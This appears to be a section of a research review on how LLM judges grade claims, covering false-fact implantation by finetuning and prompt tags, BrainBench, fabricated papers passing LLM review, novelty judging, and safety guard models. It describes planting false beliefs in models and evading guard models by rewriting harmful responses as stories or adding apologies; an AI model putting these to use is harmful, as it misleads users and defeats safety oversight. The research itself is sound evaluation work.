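In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training four Qwen2.5 models on texts about 52 well-established facts, and varied the share of texts that gave a plausible wrong answer. The models preferred the wrong answer in 5% to 9% of cases when 10% of the texts were false, in 27% to 33% when half were false, and in more than 55% when at least 90% were false. The share of unclear answers barely changed, so wrong answers mostly replaced correct ones.

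At the halfway point, the new texts gave the true and false answers equally often. Typically, 25% to 35% of the models' answers were unclear, so the models gave the right answer less than half the time. The total amount of text was fixed, so more false texts meant fewer true ones, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

Slocum and colleagues planted false facts one at a time and tested in more depth whether the model believed them. For each of 24 facts, they described a world in which it was true and had a model write 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result. Belief had to pass three kinds of test:

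- **Use in related tasks.** A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write the software for a smart oven.
- **Resistance to challenge.** The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, had another model argue with it, or asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the planted fact.
- **Internal representation.** Probes tested whether the planted fact looked like a true statement in the model's activations.

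How well a fact took hold depended on how plausible it had been beforehand.

| Kind of planted falsehood | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Held; the strictest probes couldn't tell any of these from true statements |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Held; 3 of 5 escaped the strictest probes |
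| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held, but the strictest probes detected it |
| Plainly false | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under challenge, and the probes detected it |

The probability the original model gave the false answer predicted success fairly well, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the plainly false claims gained most from additional documents. Attributing the claims to respected people and institutions made no clear difference.

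The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticize a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. A model's answers therefore don't reliably predict how it will grade the same claim. The researchers also compared training on varied documents with training on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description. The paraphrases worked about as well on direct questions but much less well on questions about the consequences of the fact. A judge could thus learn to accept a repeated claim without connecting it to much else.

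Planting claims in a model's training documents is the closest available test of whether familiarity causes acceptance, because the tester decides what the model reads and can compare it with the same model before training. But the documents also contain explanations and supporting detail, and a model that accepts a planted claim may have learned from these, as it would from a good textbook. The experiment shows that training changed the verdict, but not whether repetition or content caused the change.

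A November 2026 successor, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), plants new facts through the prompt instead of training the model on each one. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag that contained the fact. They then put new facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, this rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The method worked less well for facts about events after the model's training cutoff, because the model tended to attribute them to the prompt. When challenged, models also abandoned beliefs planted this way more easily than beliefs planted by training on a single fact.

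The method can't replace documents in a test of familiarity, because the new claim appears only once, in the prompt. In the study, models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real entities from invented ones, while the model trained with tags kept most of that ability. A tester who plants claims should check for this damage, for instance by asking the trained judge whether Hogwarts is real, before drawing conclusions about the original judge's behavior.

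### An experiment that would settle more

To separate repetition from content, an experiment needs claims that the judge has met often without learning that they are true. It also needs a route to the truth that doesn't depend on how often the claim appears. Comparisons between invented objects provide both:

1. Invent pairs of bridges and give each bridge a length. The claim is that one is longer than the other, such as "The Torvane Bridge is longer than the Ellisk Bridge". Make half of the claims true.
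2. For each pair, write 100 documents that give the length of one bridge or the other and never compare them.
3. Write another 1,000 documents that mention both bridges, and include the claim in 0, 10, 100 or all 1,000 of them. The names are then equally familiar at every dose.
4. Have the documents assert the claim for a third of the pairs and deny it for another third. For the rest, they raise it without an answer, as a quiz question would.
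5. Mix in ordinary web text and train an open model on everything. Repeat the training with the claims moved to different doses.
6. Ask the model whether each claim is true, once in the documents' wording and once in new wording. Then ask again with both lengths in the prompt.

The table shows how acceptance should change with the dose under each of the four explanations for a correct verdict.

| Explanation | Documents assert the claim | Documents deny it | Documents leave it open | Both lengths in the prompt |
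|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | rises | rises | rises | still rises |
| Remembered fact | rises | falls | flat | little change |
| Reasoning from evidence | flat: true accepted, false rejected | the same | the same | remaining errors shrink |
| Sensible prior | rises | rises | rises | effect of dose disappears |

Documents that deny the claim or leave it open, as quiz questions do, are the most informative because they give the judge no evidence for it. By contrast, a thousand documents asserting that one bridge is longer than another are some evidence that it is, so a careful judge might reasonably trust them over its own comparison. If acceptance rises with the number of documents only when the claim is worded as it is in them, the judge is responding to the wording. If acceptance also rises when the claim is reworded, the judge is responding to the claim.

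Suppose that, among claims the documents leave open, the judge accepts 60% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones at a dose of zero, and 85% of the true ones and 70% of the false ones at a dose of 1,000. Its d′ is 0.51 at both doses, while c falls from 0 to −0.78, so repetition would have moved only the acceptance threshold. If d′ is near zero at every dose, the tester should ask the model for the two lengths. A judge that can't recall them lacks knowledge, and one that recalls them but doesn't compare them has a reasoning problem.

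With 115 claims for each combination of truth, dose and treatment, the design needs 2,300 claims and about 2.5 million documents. At the prices Slocum and colleagues paid, writing the documents would cost between $1,000 and $5,000, plus the cost of training on more than a billion tokens. The judge has no old belief about these bridges to overcome, but doses of up to 1,000 may still be too low to have an effect, so a small pilot should come first.

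No published study appears to have run this experiment. Churina and colleagues varied the dose, but only for facts the models already knew, and they measured which answer a model preferred, not how it graded other people's claims. Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents and included a task close to grading, but their documents always supported the planted claim. In Metales and colleagues' work on copied news, one model learned true and false claims about invented people, and a separate model judged them. A learner trained on every copy absorbed 86% of the false claims, against 83% for one that accepted each claim only once. Both learners also reviewed accepted claims repeatedly during training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of a single exposure.

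## Judging scientific results, papers and ideas

In a well-known 2024 result, language models identified the real findings of neuroscience studies more often than neuroscientists did, by choosing the more predictable text. This seems to conflict with the expectation that grading by familiarity does the most damage in science, where a finding worth publishing usually adds to what is already in print or contradicts it.

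### Choosing results by probability

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from 200 abstracts of papers published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each abstract, a neuroscientist wrote an altered version that changed the main result, for example by turning a decrease into an increase, but kept the background and methods the same. The researchers computed each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the version with lower perplexity as the model's choice, without asking it a question.

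Fifteen models chose the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Counting only answers from the top fifth in self-rated expertise on each item raised the human score to just 66.2%.

The BrainBench abstracts might have been in the models' training data, so Luo and colleagues ran several checks. One compares a model's perplexity on a passage with how well an ordinary compression program can shrink it. A passage that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict has probably been memorized. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but BrainBench did not. The check is weak, however, because for models with known training data, scientific articles from inside and outside that data gave largely overlapping results. It can detect a speech that appeared many times in training, but probably not an abstract that appeared once.

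The other checks are more convincing. Models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones. They would have if preprints had leaked into training. The researchers also trained small models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, leaving out preprints and the test items. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, scored 63%, and one with 774 million scored 72%. With 200 items the standard error is about 3 points, so the larger model probably beat the experts without seeing the answers in training.

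Accuracy dropped sharply when the models saw only the sentences containing the result, and it also dropped when the surrounding sentences came from other abstracts in the same subfield. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models combine the result with the background and methods. That is plausible, but the surrounding text could also help by revealing which version was altered, for instance if the conclusion still fits the original result slightly better. The people who wrote the altered versions tried to prevent this. Keeping the background and methods but cutting everything after the result would test whether they succeeded.

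A follow-up makes it harder to say what the models had learned. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained three sizes of the same small model on the same papers with the characters in reverse order. These models scored slightly higher on BrainBench than models trained on normal text, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). With only three models of each kind, the comparison could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

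Probability theory makes this less strange than it sounds. If M stands for the methods and R for the result, then

$$P(M)\,P(R \mid M) = P(R)\,P(M \mid R)$$

A model that reads forwards predicts the result from the methods, and one that reads backwards predicts the methods from the result. An ideal model would give the whole abstract the same probability either way. In practice, perplexity was higher on the reversed text, but the model's choice depends only on the difference in perplexity between two versions of the same abstract. A model can therefore succeed on BrainBench without reading the way people do. Such a model could still understand the claims, if understanding means that its verdicts follow the truth when claims are equally familiar.

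### What a probable result tells a judge

Researchers usually treat low perplexity as a sign that a model's training data included a text or something like it. On BrainBench, perplexity predicts the results of studies. Those results were probably not in the training data, so the models' probabilities most likely reflect patterns across thousands of earlier studies. A judge that used these probabilities would be drawing on information about neuroscience, not just familiarity with wording.

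However, the same judge would have a serious weakness in judging real findings that it rates as improbable. BrainBench counts a model's choice as wrong exactly when the model assigns the real finding a lower probability than the alternative. The 18.6% of choices that were wrong are therefore all cases of this kind. By definition, the model's accuracy is zero on these findings and 100% on the rest.

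Grading one abstract at a time would also be harder than choosing between a real abstract and an altered version of it. The two versions share their topic, their names and nearly all their wording, so most sources of familiarity affect both equally. Suppose the real abstract on a popular topic has a perplexity of 8.0 and the altered one 8.2, while on an obscure topic the real one has 12.0 and the altered one 12.3. A model that picks the version with the lower perplexity gets both pairs right. But no single cut-off accepts both real abstracts and rejects both altered ones, because the false claim about the popular topic is more predictable than the true claim about the obscure one.

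BrainBench also counts the result the researchers reported as the right answer, even if it later fails to replicate. The test therefore measures how well a model predicts what neuroscientists will publish, which matches what is true only to the extent that the field's findings are correct.

A panel of models may not fix the blind spot, because the models made similar mistakes. Luo and colleagues measured how hard each item was for each model, and these difficulties correlated at 0.75 on average between models but only 0.15 between models and experts. Adding another model would mostly repeat the existing errors, so a neuroscientist would add more variety to the panel.

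### Papers about experiments that never took place

A full paper gives a judge more evidence than an abstract, but also more opportunities to be misled. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write AI research papers with invented results. They tried five ways of making the papers look convincing, individually and all together. Three OpenAI models from 2025 (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed the papers using a standard scoring form.

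To decide which scores counted as acceptance, the researchers ran the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference that accepted about 32% of its submissions. A cutoff at an average score of 7 came closest to reproducing that rate. With that cutoff, the panel accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on the approach, so they did at least about as well as real submissions and sometimes twice as well. With a looser cutoff, at which people would accept a real paper about half the time, the panel accepted between 49% and 82%.

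That doesn't by itself prove the reviewers graded by familiarity. They had only the text, which may not show that data were invented. The study had no human reviewers for comparison, so experts might have accepted many of the same papers. The reviewers also came from the same developer as the writer, and Awuni and colleagues found that judges tend to favour answers from their own model family.

The LLM reviewers often gave acceptance-level scores to papers they had flagged for integrity concerns. Depending on the approach, o3 flagged 26% to 51% of the papers, and it still gave acceptance-level scores to between 26% and 52% of those. For o4-mini, that share reached 100% in three of the six conditions, but it flagged so few papers that these percentages rest on a handful of cases. A reader who trusted these scores would be mistaking plausibility for verification, which Loru and colleagues call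 epistemia.

The researchers also told the reviewers to look for fabrication as part of the review, using a mixed set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers flagged by at least one reviewer rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. In a second variant, the reviewers only looked for fabrication and wrote no review. Jiang and colleagues describe detection as barely better than chance, which is fair for o4-mini and GPT-4.1 but doesn't match the signal-detection measures for o3. In these measures, a flag counts as "yes", so a negative c means that the model flags papers readily.

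| Instruction to o3 | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the paper and check for fabrication | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% | 1.03 | −0.39 |
| Only check for fabrication | 98.0% | 84.0% | 57% | 1.06 | −1.52 |

The second instruction made o3 flag almost every paper, which lowered its accuracy but apparently not its ability to tell fabricated papers from real ones. (With 50 papers of each kind, the standard errors of d′ are about 0.3 and 0.5.) But o3 may have been detecting machine-written prose rather than fabrication, since a model wrote all the fabricated papers and people presumably wrote most of the real ones. Including machine-written papers about real experiments would show which it was detecting.

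### Novelty is a separate question

Judges of research ideas usually have to rate both novelty and validity. Familiarity ought to lower the first rating and raise the second, because an idea that resembles earlier work is less novel but, other things being equal, more likely to be true. A judge that rates familiar ideas higher on both is not distinguishing novelty from validity. Tutone and colleagues' judge had this problem with stories, rating predictable ones higher even for originality.

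Scientists distinguish between whether a hypothesis is new and whether it is likely to be true, according to the largest study of the subject, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 models propose hypotheses based on the background of recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They sent the hypotheses to the scientists who wrote those preprints, and 6,749 of them returned 25,139 sets of ratings covering novelty, feasibility, the probability that the hypothesis is true, and willingness to adopt it. The more a hypothesis resembled the scientist's own, the more probable and the less novel they rated it.

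Three models then rated the same hypotheses using the same instructions. Their correlations with the experts stayed below 0.35 on every criterion, even when they searched the literature, which gave the best results. The models did best on the probability of truth. Their ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale, which makes it hard to rank the hypotheses, and encouraging them to use extreme scores barely helped.

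This is a poor result, although disagreement among the experts may explain part of it. If two experts' ratings of the same idea correlate at r, a judge that perfectly predicted the average expert would correlate at only √r with any one of them. With r = 0.4, for example, the ceiling would be 0.63. Nobody had tested these hypotheses either, so a rating of "probably true" is a forecast by someone who tends to favour ideas like their own. The study shows that models disagree with experts about which hypotheses are promising, but it can't show whether the models or the experts are right.

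Bao and colleagues also tested whether automated measures could pick which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated more novel. Perplexity given the background performed near chance, as did counts of unusual word sequences, so improbable wording evidently doesn't make an idea seem new to an expert.

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) report that LLM judges and experts reached opposite verdicts on novelty. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions reconstructed from published computer science papers. GPT-5.5 read the earlier work that each paper built on and proposed five questions of its own. In 50 cases, two experts and two LLM judges decided whether the published paper's question or the model's was less obvious.

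| Evaluator | Preferred the paper's question | Preferred the model's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Second expert | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The scoring partly explains the judges' preference for the model's questions. A judge scored all five of them, and only the highest score was compared with the real question's score. If a judge gave all six questions random scores without ties, the model would win five times in six, or 83%. Ties reduce that figure, but the comparison still favours the model. The experts compared the real question with only one of the five, selected as the best, and didn't know which was which. Their preference for the real question is therefore stronger evidence than the judges' preference, though only the first expert's is clearly distinguishable from chance.

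The experts complained that the model's questions were narrow and stuck too closely to the background papers. But the real questions were closer to those papers than the model's were, by a standard measure of similarity in meaning. So closeness to earlier text doesn't capture what the experts meant by "narrow".

Judgments of novelty also depend heavily on the prompt. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, paired ideas from highly rated conference submissions with ideas that an older model had generated in one attempt. Six judges picked the more novel idea in each pair. One version of the prompt stated that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Removing that information changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs and lowered its accuracy by 52.6 percentage points. Giving judges related papers raised accuracy by at most 16 points and often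 made no clear difference.

None of these novelty results shows that a judge will be wrong about validity. A judge may be very bad at deciding whether a hypothesis is original and still be good at deciding whether the evidence supports it. The practical danger is a single overall score, which can hide the difference between a high mark for one quality and a low mark for the other.

### What experts know but don't write down

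The sociologist Harry Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne argue that LLM judges lack something that reading cannot supply. Their paper, *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, was accepted by the philosophy journal *Synthese* in February 2026. Their main example comes from a survey by Collins, who has studied gravitational-wave physicists for 45 years. He sent physicists a paper attacking the standard method of detecting gravitational waves. One of them called it professionally done, with clear figures and well-explained equations, but they all chose to ignore it.

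Collins combined the physicists' answers with his own knowledge of the field to list eight reasons. Their specialist training had directed their attention elsewhere, and something about the paper's style was off. They had never heard of the journal, the author or the article. The author had achieved little, and the paper and journal relied on a small circle of people citing each other. The paper was also a typical attack on relativity, a genre physicists had stopped taking seriously.

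Collins and Thorne argue that scientists acquire this kind of judgment by talking to each other in small groups, which models can't join. Models learn from written text, and a new idea has hardly any written record, so its statistics are bound to be unfavourable whether it comes from a crank or a genius.

Most of the physicists' reasons concern the source of the paper rather than its content, and three of them amount to "I have never come across this". The physicists were themselves relying on familiarity. They used it to decide what to read, which is reasonable when there is far too much, but it doesn't establish whether a claim is true. Two of the physicists acknowledged that they might be missing a real insight.

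Much of this knowledge also leaves a written trace. A judge with a search tool can look up an author's record or see who cites whom. Collins and Thorne grant that models might arrive at similar criteria from text alone, but they object that statistical criteria would rule out all innovation. BrainBench suggests that this objection is too strong, at least for ordinary research, because models predicted new results better than specialists did. Some of what experts know may be unwritten, but it can evidently be recorded in examples that a model can learn from. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on scientists' ratings. Given two biology hypotheses, it picked the one a scientist had rated more probable 67% of the time, compared with 55% for a leading off-the-shelf model for predicting human preferences. On a different task, judging which of two papers is better, two conference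 reviewers agree 61% of the time.

Collins and Thorne also offer an experiment based on the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, one hiding a car and two hiding goats. The host opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a chance to switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car. In 2023, ChatGPT gave the standard answer, to switch, even when the doors were made of glass and the contestant could see the car. Later models got the glass version right, which Collins and Thorne suspect was because people had written about it online or developers had corrected it by hand.

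In April 2025, researchers tested 20 models on a version of the Monty Hall problem that nobody had written about, in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the game. All 20 recommended switching. All ten people whose replies were counted considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. But the two groups didn't do quite the same task, because the researchers first explained the original puzzle to the people, which may have hinted that something had changed. They also excluded four of the 14 human replies, two because they gave no explanation and two because they disputed the original solution. Even if all four count as missing the point, 10 of the 14 people saw it and no model did. At least two of those ten got the probabilities wrong, so the people were better at noticing the context but not always better at reasoning.

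The experiment resembles the swapped-reference tests, where judges also relied on a familiar answer over the information in the prompt. Collins and Thorne cite a clearer case. Someone told GPT-4o that a dead cat had been put in a box with a radioactive isotope and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. The model answered 50%, as if the question were about Schrödinger's cat.

They predict that models will solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two of publication, because people will have discussed it. Even if models do solve it, that won't settle the argument, since a model that had become better at reasoning would solve it too. Researchers could instead compare older and newer models on new puzzles kept off the internet. If the newer models do better, the improvement can't come from written solutions to those puzzles.

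### Judges with something to check against

The best agreement between LLM judges and scientists comes from a benchmark about equations. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to find formulas that fit scientific data, in 118 problems from six disciplines. A judge, GPT-5.4-mini, decided whether each formula met the scientific requirements of its field. On 135 sampled items, its agreement with the majority of five experts gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. In a related task, comparing a submitted formula with the true one, kappa was 0.84. Both figures are within the range of agreement between pairs of experts.

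This judge assessed validity using a fixed checklist drawn from published papers, and it could run code to test whether a formula behaved as each item required. When it compared formulas, it was given the correct one. It needed this help because a good fit to the data was a poor guide to validity. When two models' formulas for the same problem fit unequally well, the better-fitting one was also the more valid only 53.6% of the time, counting ties in validity as half. For example, one formula fit a set of nuclear data closely by including a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

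The same model did much worse without the checklist. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini produce several formulas for each problem and then choose the best, with no feedback from the evaluation. In groups of five, 60% of its choices were inferior to another formula in the group that was at least as good on both fit and validity and better on one of them. The reasoning settings may have differed between the two tasks, and choosing among its own formulas differs somewhat from grading formulas it didn't write. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the judge's reliability came from the checklist and the code.

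Formal proof is the most extreme form of this kind of help. A mathematician or an AI system writes out every step of an argument in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker verifies each one.

Familiarity doesn't affect a proof checker, which accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Reputation can mislead human readers. In the early 1980s, mathematicians announced that they had finished classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The proof of one part, the quasithin case, was incomplete, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap only in 2004. A judge relying on familiarity would probably have passed the unfinished proof, while a proof checker would have rejected it. A proof checker can't confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, so people still have to do that.

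A model that can write a proof that passes a proof checker may still be poor at finding errors in an ordinary written proof. During formalization, an agent can try a step, see it fail, and try again thousands of times, but a judge asked for a verdict gets no such correction. A good test would be to give a judge, without the proof checker, faulty passages from published proofs with known errors and sound passages from the same papers, then compute d′. The judge's training cutoff should precede the discovery of the errors, because otherwise the judge may have read about them.

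Most of science has no equivalent of a proof checker. A judge can rerun an analysis or compare a claim with the data behind it, but it can't repeat the experiment. The evidence from the equation benchmark therefore supports using judges where a checklist, code or data can determine the answer, but it is only weak evidence of how well they judge a biology paper from its text alone.

### Start with true results that contradict the literature

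Someone planning to use a scientific judge should first test it on true findings that go against what most earlier papers report. These are the findings that matter most to science, and ordinary tests contain too few of them to reveal a problem. BrainBench's altered abstracts suggest an efficient way to build a crossed design:

1. Collect findings published after the judge's training cutoff. Half should confirm what earlier reviews of the subject concluded, and half should contradict it. Prefer findings that an independent study has since replicated.
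2. Write a reversed version of each. Reversing a finding that contradicts the literature gives a falsehood that fits the literature, and reversing one that confirms it gives a falsehood that doesn't.
3. Remove the names of authors, institutions and journals.
4. Have the judge grade each version separately for validity, and ask about novelty in a different run.
5. Repeat the test with the methods and data included.

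Suppose a judge accepts 80% of true findings that fit the literature, 30% of true findings that contradict it, 70% of false findings that fit it, and 20% of false findings that contradict it. Its truth effect is 0.10, while the effect of fitting the literature is 0.50. It is right 55% of the time on the crossed set, but about 71% of the time on an ordinary test in which 81% of the real findings fit the literature.

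Surprising findings are scarce. If about 19% of real findings are surprising, as on BrainBench, a tester would have to screen around 600 to get the 115 needed to detect a modest effect. Null results are a good place to look for them. Bao and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of abstracts in medicine and social science since 2010 contain no report of a null result, so a judge's training data includes relatively few of them.

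Many surprising findings are wrong, so a judge that doubts them isn't necessarily biased. Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, and a study would detect a real effect 80% of the time and report an effect 5% of the time when there is none. A positive result multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05 = 16, which raises the probability to 64%, so some doubt is still justified. A second, independent positive result raises it to 97%, which leaves very little reason for doubt.

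To tell a sensible prior from a preference for the familiar, a tester can show the judge the first study of a surprising finding alone, then together with its replication. A judge with a sensible prior should become much more likely to accept the finding, while one that prefers familiar claims will hardly change its judgment. The test also needs surprising claims backed by two weak or flawed studies, because otherwise a judge that accepts any replicated claim would pass.

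## Grading the safety of model behaviour

A safety judge decides whether a chatbot's response would help someone cause harm, breaks a stated policy, or misstates a fact in a way that matters. Developers use the verdicts to calculate a model's harm rate, block responses before users see them, and supply rewards in training. Whether a response is safe depends on a policy as well as on the response, so no experiment can settle it in the way that a replication can help settle whether a surprising finding is true.

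*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) splits the decision into two steps. The judge first identifies a text's risk category, if any, and its severity. It then applies a policy that turns category and severity into "safe" or "unsafe". For example, the statement that women have historically been discriminated against belongs to the category "violence and hate", but the paper's main policy treats it as safe because it is neutral information.

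Familiarity can affect both steps. A judge may fail to recognize a harm described in new slang, or take a standard refusal phrase as proof of safety. It may also apply the policy most common in its training data instead of the one in the prompt. That last behaviour is a fixed policy rather than a preference for familiar text, and a developer may have intended it.

### Refusals, styles and kinds of harm

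Safe responses to dangerous requests often begin with an apology, so a judge could learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, paired each response with a copy that differed only in an added apology, so the right answer was always a tie, and asked 11 judges which was safer. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy by 97 percentage points (wins minus losses) and GPT-4o by 83, while Command R Plus was almost unaffected and Command R favoured the original by 49. In comparisons between two models' responses, the apology changed win rates by at most 15 points.

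Those judges date from 2023 and 2024, but ordinary tests can still reward this shortcut. If most of the safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge can match the human labels just by detecting apologies.

Style can matter even without such a phrase. In *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), a model rewrote 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news or stories. Human annotators gave the new versions almost exactly the same labels as the originals. The judges were four guard models, which developers train to classify content as safe or unsafe. When the responses were rewritten as stories, the share of harmful ones that the judges missed rose from 12% to 36% for HarmBench's judge, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. LLaMA Guard missed no more than before.

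If a "harmful" verdict counts as a "yes", ShieldGemma's d′ hardly changed (1.28 to 1.23) while its c rose from 0.64 to 1.14, so it flagged fewer of both harmful and harmless responses. HarmBench's judge may also have become worse at telling the two apart (its d′ fell from 1.95 to 1.44), but the standard error of each d′ is about 0.3. Stories are common in training text, but harmful answers told as stories are presumably rarer in the examples used to train guard models.

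Judges also seem less dependable on some kinds of harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared responses about violence and crime with responses about automated decisions and regulated advice, such as finance. They translated the responses into five languages and checked whether each of six judges kept its verdict. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Gemma 3 27B had an alpha of 0.75 on violence but 0.29 on advice, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.80 on violence and 0.46 on advice.

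The contrast is partly an artefact. Gemma gave the same verdict on advice 98.75% of the time, but alpha is low because nearly every verdict was "safe". Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a model shouldn't give it. This is a disagreement about policy, and the study can't show which judge was right without human labels.

Gaps in training data are a plausible reason for uneven performance. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing datasets for guard models each cover only some risks and classify them inconsistently. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that guard models were usually right when they flagged something but missed many harmful items, and suggests that some risks are under-represented in their development. However, *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that a small guard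 model generalized to risk topics its developers had left out of its training. But the underlying language model had probably read about those topics, so they weren't new in the way that a harm invented after the training cutoff would be.

### New slang and local knowledge

Alloula and colleagues tested material that was new to the judges. Their NovelPrompts set has 194 English requests that each depend on an expression or event from after July 2024, close to many of the judges' cutoffs. MultilingualPrompts has 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which require local knowledge. Thirteen judges graded the requests without an explanation, with a short explanation of the difficult term, and with an explanation taken from a different request.

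The correct explanation raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06 on NovelPrompts but brought no consistent benefit on MultilingualPrompts. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harms caught. The irrelevant explanations made little difference on either set. Judges kept their verdicts on more than 70% of the multilingual requests and changed them about twice as often on the novel ones.

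Keeping 70% of verdicts is not excessive, because an unchanged verdict may be correct. The judges' balanced accuracy on the multilingual requests was 67%, so about a third of their verdicts were wrong, and a judge that used the explanations perfectly would have changed about that many. It is more worrying that the changes the judges made did not consistently improve their verdicts.

The researchers had predicted that judges would change their verdicts more often on requests with rare words. To test this, they sampled 10 billion tokens per language from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and scored each request by the frequency of its rarest word. This is a corpus count like those described earlier, and the judges' own training data may differ. As predicted, on both sets, the rarer the word, the more often judges changed their verdicts when given an explanation.

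This result fits a sensible prior better than a bias towards familiar text, because a judge with little information about a term should rely on an explanation of it. An explanation of a rare term also adds more information, so the correlation doesn't show that familiarity itself makes verdicts harder to change.

Word frequency also does not capture new meanings of common words. "Learn Chinese" became a taunt for underperforming athletes, implying they will end up playing in China. No judge changed its verdict on the request containing that phrase, though the request looks harmless under either meaning.

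### Fixed policies and changed instructions

In their other main experiment, Alloula and colleagues kept the requests the same and changed the policy. One new policy made every mention of self-harm safe and all sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a listed topic unsafe, even neutral information. On the multilingual set, following the new policies would have changed over 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. Removing the policy from the prompt changed accuracy by no more than about 0.02, which suggests that the judges had been applying a policy learned in training.

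Two controls help explain the rigidity. When only ball sports counted as unsafe, most judges graded over 95% of a set of sports-related responses correctly, so they could follow an unfamiliar policy that didn't conflict with their training. When the researchers kept the usual topics but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often in response to a new policy. Balanced accuracy rose in eight of ten comparisons, but in one it fell from 68% to 49%, about the level of guessing.

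Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found judges much more responsive. Four judges read records of AI agents' actions, and switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. The figures are higher partly because the researchers drew half of their main sample from cases where human annotators' strict and lenient labels differ, which make up only about 10% of the full benchmark. A judge that followed both policies perfectly would therefore change about half of its verdicts. Strict and lenient versions of a standard policy are also probably more common in training data than a policy that reverses particular categories.

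To find out whether a judge is applying a fixed policy or is biased towards familiar text, a tester can describe the same harm in old and new terms, explain the new ones, and ask for verdicts on both descriptions under two policies. A judge with a fixed policy will give the same verdict in all four cases, while one biased towards familiar text will judge the two descriptions differently under both policies, even with the new terms explained.

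Whether a fixed policy is a fault depends on who is using the judge. The operator of a public chatbot may want child abuse material flagged even if a prompt permits it, and Alloula and colleagues suggest that developers may have deliberately made guard models resistant to policy changes in the prompt. A newspaper whose reporters write about violence needs a judge that follows the newspaper's policy. As with swapped references, the tester has to decide in advance whether the judge should follow the prompt or its own fixed policy.

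A judge's threshold for harm can shift with the wording of its prompt, even when the policy stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve differently worded prompts containing the same definition of harm. The harm rate it measured for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Copyright cases were the most sensitive, with a range of 39.6 points across prompts. The rate for harassment didn't change, but the judge found no harmful harassment responses under any prompt, so this is little evidence of stability. Weng and colleagues found that rewording the policy had a smaller effect, at most 9.1 points above the noise between runs. For GPT-5.6-sol, a stronger judge, they found no effect above that noise.

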